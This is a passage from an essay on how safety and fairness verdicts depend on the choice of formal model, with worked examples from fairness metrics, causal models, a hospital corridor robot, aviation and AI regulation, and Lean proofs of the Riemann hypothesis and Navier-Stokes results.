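Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

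false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the precision is 70% and the miss rate 30% in both.

| | Group with p = 50% | Group with p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and rated high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

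This gap follows from the arithmetic. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to the second's at the same precision, the program would have to miss 70% of the first group's reoffenders, which would make the miss rates differ. A program that rates some people high-risk can satisfy both formalizations only if p is the same in both groups or its high-risk ratings are never wrong. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With the example's precision and miss rate, the false-positive rates would be about 31% and 19%.

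A regulator who demands both readings therefore rejects every realistic program, so better engineering cannot end the dispute. Somebody has to decide what "equally" means. The purpose of the ratings may help, because the conflict disappears if that purpose rules out one of the readings. If a high-risk rating brings a stricter penalty, a higher false-positive rate means that more people in one group receive that penalty without going on to reoffend. But courts also use some risk scores to decide who gets help, and an undeserved high-risk rating then does less harm.

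### Someone has to choose the models

Requiring safety under every admissible model depends on which models are admissible, and it may be unclear where that set ends. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that this can be a serious problem for questions about causes, such as whether a robot's action caused an injury. If the definition of cause ignores what normally happens, adding variables to a model can switch the answer between yes and no infinitely often, even when the relations among the original variables stay the same.

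Halpern's models consist of variables and equations linking them. Roughly, A caused B if B would not have happened without A, perhaps with some other variables set to values they did not actually have. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives.

A person is given an antidote but no poison. In a simple model, the person survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This model counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because if there had been poison, the person would have lived only with the antidote. Most people would disagree that the antidote was a cause. A more detailed model adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, and the person survives if there is no poison or the antidote neutralizes it. Since the antidote neutralized nothing, this model does not count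 it as a cause. The two models agree on how the simple model's variables are connected, but disagree on whether the antidote caused survival.

Adding more variables can reverse the verdict again. Suppose A and B both happened and are unrelated. Add a variable X that is normally 1, and let B not happen if A and X are both 0. A is then a cause of B, because B depends on A when X is 0. Adding another variable, suitably tied to X, makes A no longer a cause, and adding yet another makes it a cause again. Halpern proves that the verdict can alternate forever, even though each new model preserves all the relations in the one before.

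If all these models are admissible, whether A caused B depends on which one is used. Halpern proposes ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring possibilities that are less normal than what actually happened. If it is abnormal for a new variable to take a value other than the one its equation gives, then adding variables can change the verdict on a single event from "cause" to "not a cause", but never the reverse. Halpern concedes that this assumption is strong, but considers it reasonable in many cases because the things people leave out of a story usually take their expected values.

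Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, suggest another test for whether a model is detailed enough. If adding more variables to the model never changes the verdict, that is a strong reason to accept it as detailed enough. In practice, a modeller can try only a limited number of additions, so a verdict that appears stable may still change.

The word "admissible" can also be vague, as Fine notes. Logging once a second was a mistake for the corridor robot, while logging a thousand times a second was acceptable. Suppose the robot moves at two metres a second and every recorded distance is at least one metre. Between records, it could still have come within 0.87 m of a person at two records a second, and within 0.98 m at five. There is no obvious rate at which the formula becomes admissible. Whoever sets the limit may decide the verdict, and a manufacturer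 has an interest in a small set of admissible models, while an opponent of the robot has an interest in a large one.

### Weighing the models

A regulator could weight models by how probable they are. Suppose the data rule out all but three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 9% | 20% |
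| Third | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is about 2.8%, and the worst case is 90%. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues is a compromise between the two. With α = 0.05, it leaves out the third theory, whose weight of 1% is less than 0.05 times the three theories' combined weight of 100%. Its risk estimate is therefore the second theory's 20%. If the limit is 5%, the action passes under the average, but the guardrail blocks it.

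This method is better suited to disagreements about how the world works than to disagreements about meaning. More data usually make the true theory of the world more probable, but two readings of a rule can predict exactly the same data. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, "harm" means that harm has occurred in one theory and that the system has recorded harm in the other. While the recording works, the ratio of the theories' probabilities never changes. If it fails, the second theory gains probability relative to the first, even though the second is wrong. The indicator light at Three Mile Island had the same defect. A small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set with high probability until the recording first fails. While both remain in the set, a cautious system could avoid tampering with the records, as long as the correct theory treats tampering as harmful.

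Bengio and colleagues propose representing the ambiguity of a written safety rule as a probability distribution over formal readings, but leave open how to construct it. Equally faithful readings by definition give no reason for unequal weights, but equal weights depend on how finely the readings are divided. For example, if "distance to the nearest part" is one of two readings and is split into one that includes clothing and one that doesn't, its combined weight rises from a half to two thirds.

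### A formula that is strong enough

Engineers may not need to list every reading the author could have intended if one formula implies them all. A system that satisfies that formula is safe under every such reading. For example, a robot that stays at least two metres from everybody's torso also stays at least one metre from their hands, assuming nobody's reach exceeds a metre. The entailment graphs for Amazon's cloud rules use this principle to find formulas that are safe to enforce.

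Requiring safety under every admissible model takes less knowledge of the author's intent, but it often places more demands on the system. A two-metre rule may keep the robot out of a narrow corridor. The approach also works only if making the requirement stricter in some direction makes the system safer, and some requirements have no such direction. A car that brakes earlier avoids some crashes and causes others, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety did with slow cut-ins. No realistic program satisfies both readings of fairness.

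### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, relies on a similar idea for the world model. Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model or specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the approach only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson points out that a proof about the Mars lander Perseverance covered its software and not the physical landing.

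*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's objection and replies that a world model can be a "sound overapproximation", which allows everything the real world can do and perhaps more, so it does not have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The post also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a more conservative controller if the measurements contradict the model.

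This reply is logically sound, because a proof that covers every possibility in the model also covers the real ones. But a model that allows too much can't be used to prove anything useful. A model that allowed any temperature, for example, would be true but would rule out no accident. One commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it is wrong.

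Monitoring helps much less with the specification. Another commenter on the post asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. People would have to agree on what counts as exploitation before any instrument could detect it, whereas a thermometer can show that a prediction about temperature was wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a set of specifications, which avoids committing to one interpretation, but somebody still has to choose the set.

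Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it would newly emphasise protecting critical computer systems with formally verified software, because AI was changing society sooner than expected and feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including some with physical parts.

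ARIA did not present this as a concession to the critics, but software avoids part of their objection. A program's text is already formal, so engineers have less of the physical world to model, but they still have to choose a specification. A program that provably rejects every wrong password may take slightly longer to reject one that is almost right, which helps an attacker guess the right one. Whether the program counts as secure depends on whether the specification covers timing.

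## Can an auditor check that a verdict does not depend on the model?

Someone who reads the proof about the password program may never learn that its authors had to decide whether timing counts. An auditor could bring such decisions into the open and test whether the verdict depends on them. Statisticians already do this with data analyses, and their method carries over to formal models in four steps:

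1. List the choices behind the formalization and behind the descriptions of the system and its surroundings, with the options for each.
2. Strike out the inadmissible options and justify the ones that remain.
3. Compute the verdict for every combination of the remaining options.
4. Report how often changing a single choice changes the verdict, with a witness for each change.

### Auditing the corridor robot

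Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to take the same route every day, past a spot where someone often stands with an elbow out. The auditor strikes out the once-a-second log as a mistake. Three choices remain:

- The distance runs to the person's torso or to the nearest part of the body.
- The robot ends at its hard shell or at the rubber bumper, which sticks out 3 cm further.
- The rule covers only the robot's own movement, or also a person who shifts 8 cm towards it.

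Neither the wording of the rule nor its purpose, which is to keep people from feeling crowded, settles any of these.

| Distance to | Person | Robot ends at | Closest approach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torso | stands still | shell | 1.10 m | safe |
| torso | stands still | bumper | 1.07 m | safe |
| torso | shifts 8 cm | shell | 1.02 m | safe |
| torso | shifts 8 cm | bumper | 0.99 m | unsafe |
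| nearest part | stands still | shell | 0.95 m | unsafe |
| nearest part | stands still | bumper | 0.92 m | unsafe |
| nearest part | shifts 8 cm | shell | 0.87 m | unsafe |
| nearest part | shifts 8 cm | bumper | 0.84 m | unsafe |

For each choice, four pairs of rows differ only in that choice. Switching from torso to nearest part changes the verdict in three of its four pairs. Switching the choice about the bumper changes it in one pair, as does switching the choice about the person's movement. Overall, 5 of the 12 single changes alter the verdict.

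An auditor who started from the first row and changed one choice at a time would notice only the elbow. If the rule's author then said that only the torso counts, the auditor would call the route safe and miss the combined effect of the bumper and a small movement. The witness for that case, which the auditor can put to the author, is a person who has shifted their weight and now stands 1.02 m from the shell but 0.99 m from the bumper.

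Ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 models. If the options differ only in strictness, the auditor can start with the strictest combination. Here the hospital could move the route 16 cm further away, which would raise the last row to 1.00 m and make the verdict "safe" under all eight models.

### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

Statisticians call this multiverse analysis. They list the decisions in an analysis, such as which cases to exclude, and repeat the analysis for every combination of choices. A related method, the specification curve, plots the results of all reasonable analyses in order of size and shows which decisions produced each.

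Another approach is to give several teams the same data and let each choose its own analysis. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in four European leagues and the referees they had met during their careers.

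The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the spread, so choosing the most expert team would not have resolved the disagreement.

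Critics who reanalysed the data attributed the spread in results to an ambiguous question. It could be about the plain difference between the two groups, or about the difference that remains between players who foul equally often and play in the same position, which would suggest discrimination. Some teams seemed to be looking for whatever best predicts red cards, and others were exploring the data. When the critics settled on the question about discrimination and ran hundreds of different models, the results varied much less. This is good evidence that a precise question narrows the range, but it does not show how much of the original spread came from different readings, because most teams had not stated which question they were answering and the critics could not reliably group them.

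A safety auditor should therefore separate the two kinds of choice by fixing one reading of the requirement, varying the rest of the model, and repeating this for each of the other readings. Unlike a statistician, who can replace an ambiguous question with a clearer one, the auditor often has no authority to do so and has to report the ambiguity.

Published findings in general also depend on who analyses them, though the red-card data may have been unusually open to interpretation. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 457 researchers reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. At least five people examined each claim, and they all upheld it in only 34 of the 100 studies. Requiring every analysis to agree is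 therefore much stricter than requiring most of them to. Some of the disagreement may come from undetected mistakes, so a claim could fail a unanimity requirement because one analyst made an error.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that the second step of the audit matters most. They sort decisions into three types. In some, there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, so all of them belong in the analysis. In others, one option is better and the others should be left out. In the third type, nobody knows whether the options are equivalent or one is better, and the results are only exploratory. If an analyst treats five two-way decisions as arbitrary when each has a right answer, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified. In one study of teenagers' well-being, researchers included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires.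 A single item from one of these questionnaires had an expected reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full 25 items.

### What existing rules require

Aviation comes closest to requiring such an audit. DO-333, published in 2011, supplements the software standard DO-178C with rules for formal methods. Developers must describe and justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis. If they translate a requirement into a formula, they must show by review or analysis that the formula represents the requirement conservatively, so that proving the formula establishes the requirement. For the corridor robot, this rule favours the "nearest part" reading as long as both readings are open. But DO-333 does not require a second formalization for comparison.

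UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires developers to make a safety case, which is an argument that their evidence, including any simulations, supports their claims. An independent assessor has to examine the argument. The standard leaves most methods and pass marks to the developer. An assessor could ask what happens under a different formal model, but the standard does not require that comparison.

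For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation that explains the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and why the performance metrics are appropriate. Developers can assess many of these systems themselves, but an outside body must assess others, including some biometric systems. The Act has no specific rule for formal models and doesn't require developers to test whether another admissible metric or model would change the verdict. The European standards meant to spell out the Act's duties could add such a test, but the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, that October, concerned quality management.

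UN Regulation No. 157 at least supplies two models of a careful driver, but a manufacturer doesn't have to run both.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. But a reader who trusts Lean only has to understand the statement of the theorem, because Lean checks every step of the proof.

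The Riemann Hypothesis concerns where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal version from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. In that version, for every complex number s, if zeta is zero at s and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

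The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some by outside developers, had accepted the proof. These checks establish conformance, but for fidelity the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted Mathlib's statement.

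Several things made the statement easy to audit. Mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means, so if two formal versions disagreed, at least one would be wrong. Alpöge could not have adapted the statement to suit the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal version 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is also short, although it depends on many definitions. The statement, four related theorems and the library material behind them total 51,692 declarations, compared with about 1.47 million for the whole proof.

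One way to audit a statement is to remove each condition and see what the change lets in, as *The Twenty Lines*, from the anonymous website Artificial Wasteland, does. Without the exception for −2, −4 and so on, the hypothesis would be false, since zeta is zero at −2 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The release also includes statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of zeta. These statements were written for Alpöge's library rather than taken from Mathlib. In two of them, replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would let in genuine zeros that make the statement false.

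Other formal statements are much harder to audit. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers, so that a familiar formula means something else. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the relevant definitions are spread over about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. OpenAI released 290 AI-written mathematics papers with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem.

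A model of a hospital corridor is more like the classification than the Riemann hypothesis, because it needs many definitions and no library contains ones that experts have already agreed on.

### A proof that changed in translation

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem on 8 September 2026. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that a solution can "blow up", meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. The company published a written proof and a Lean version.

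Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but show that it does not follow the written proof. In one step, the written proof bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean proof uses the first m + 5. The Lean bound is weaker because the written bound implies it, but not the reverse. In another step, the Lean bound contains an extra quantity and rests on a different argument.

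Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem, because the steps in Lean are enough to prove it. Bastounis and colleagues also do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who uses the m + 4 bound elsewhere is relying on something the cited Lean result does not establish. Engineers face the same risk if they reuse a braking distance from a safety report in which software has checked only the final claim. An auditor should therefore compare every statement that others will rely on, not just the conclusion, with its formal version.

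In a simpler example of such a mismatch, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof but did not check the argument the user had asked ChatGPT to translate.

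The paper also proves a limit on automatic translation. Suppose a textbook contains an obvious statement about 1/(n + 1), where n is the smallest natural number for which a given equation with whole-number coefficients has no solution in natural numbers. If no such n exists, the statement is about nothing and has no faithful translation. For equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always determine whether n exists. This would remain true even if the program could solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The difficulty grows without limit as the definitions become more elaborate.

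Lean does not warn the user when a defined number does not exist. For the equation x + y = n, every n has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so no number meets the textbook's definition. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, and the translated statement passes.

Safety rules can have the same problem. "Keep a metre from the nearest person" only makes sense if there is a person. In an empty corridor, a program reports a violation if it records the missing distance as 0, but not if it records it as infinite.

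The theorem applies to a translator that must answer correctly in every case. An auditor handles one requirement at a time and can answer "undecided", so the theorem rules out complete automation but not auditing. The theorem also concerns ambiguities that depend on a mathematical fact, and whether an elbow counts does not depend on one.

### Who draws up the list?

An audit can show only that a verdict holds across the options on its list, and a developer who writes the list can influence the result by leaving out an awkward option or adding harmless ones. Suppose the developer of the corridor robot adds a fourth choice, whether to round distances to the nearest millimetre, which never affects the verdict. There are now 16 models and 32 single changes, of which 10 alter the verdict. The share of changes that alter it falls from 42% to 31%, although the robot and the rule are the same. The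 figures for the original choices also stay the same. For example, changing the meaning of "distance" still alters the verdict in three quarters of its pairs. A report should therefore give a figure for each choice as well as the total.

It also helps if someone other than the developer sets the list of options before anyone computes a verdict, as happened with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This prevents people from choosing options to suit the result, but the list may still be incomplete. Del Giudice and Gangestad say much the same about scientists who publish their analysis plan in advance.

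Several teams working separately will probably find more options than one team would. The 29 red-card teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, more than a single analyst would probably have thought of. But as the gift-card task showed, independent formalizers can still read a task the same way and miss the alternative.

Reviewers can also let bad options through. People in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve specifications, including bad ones. AI reviewers don't reliably solve this problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined one of the books. Meta's paper reported that 56% of its target statements had been formalized, but McCarthy could not find a formalized statement without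 a fatal error. An auditor could measure this weakness by adding a few formulas known to be wrong to the list and counting how many the reviewers reject.
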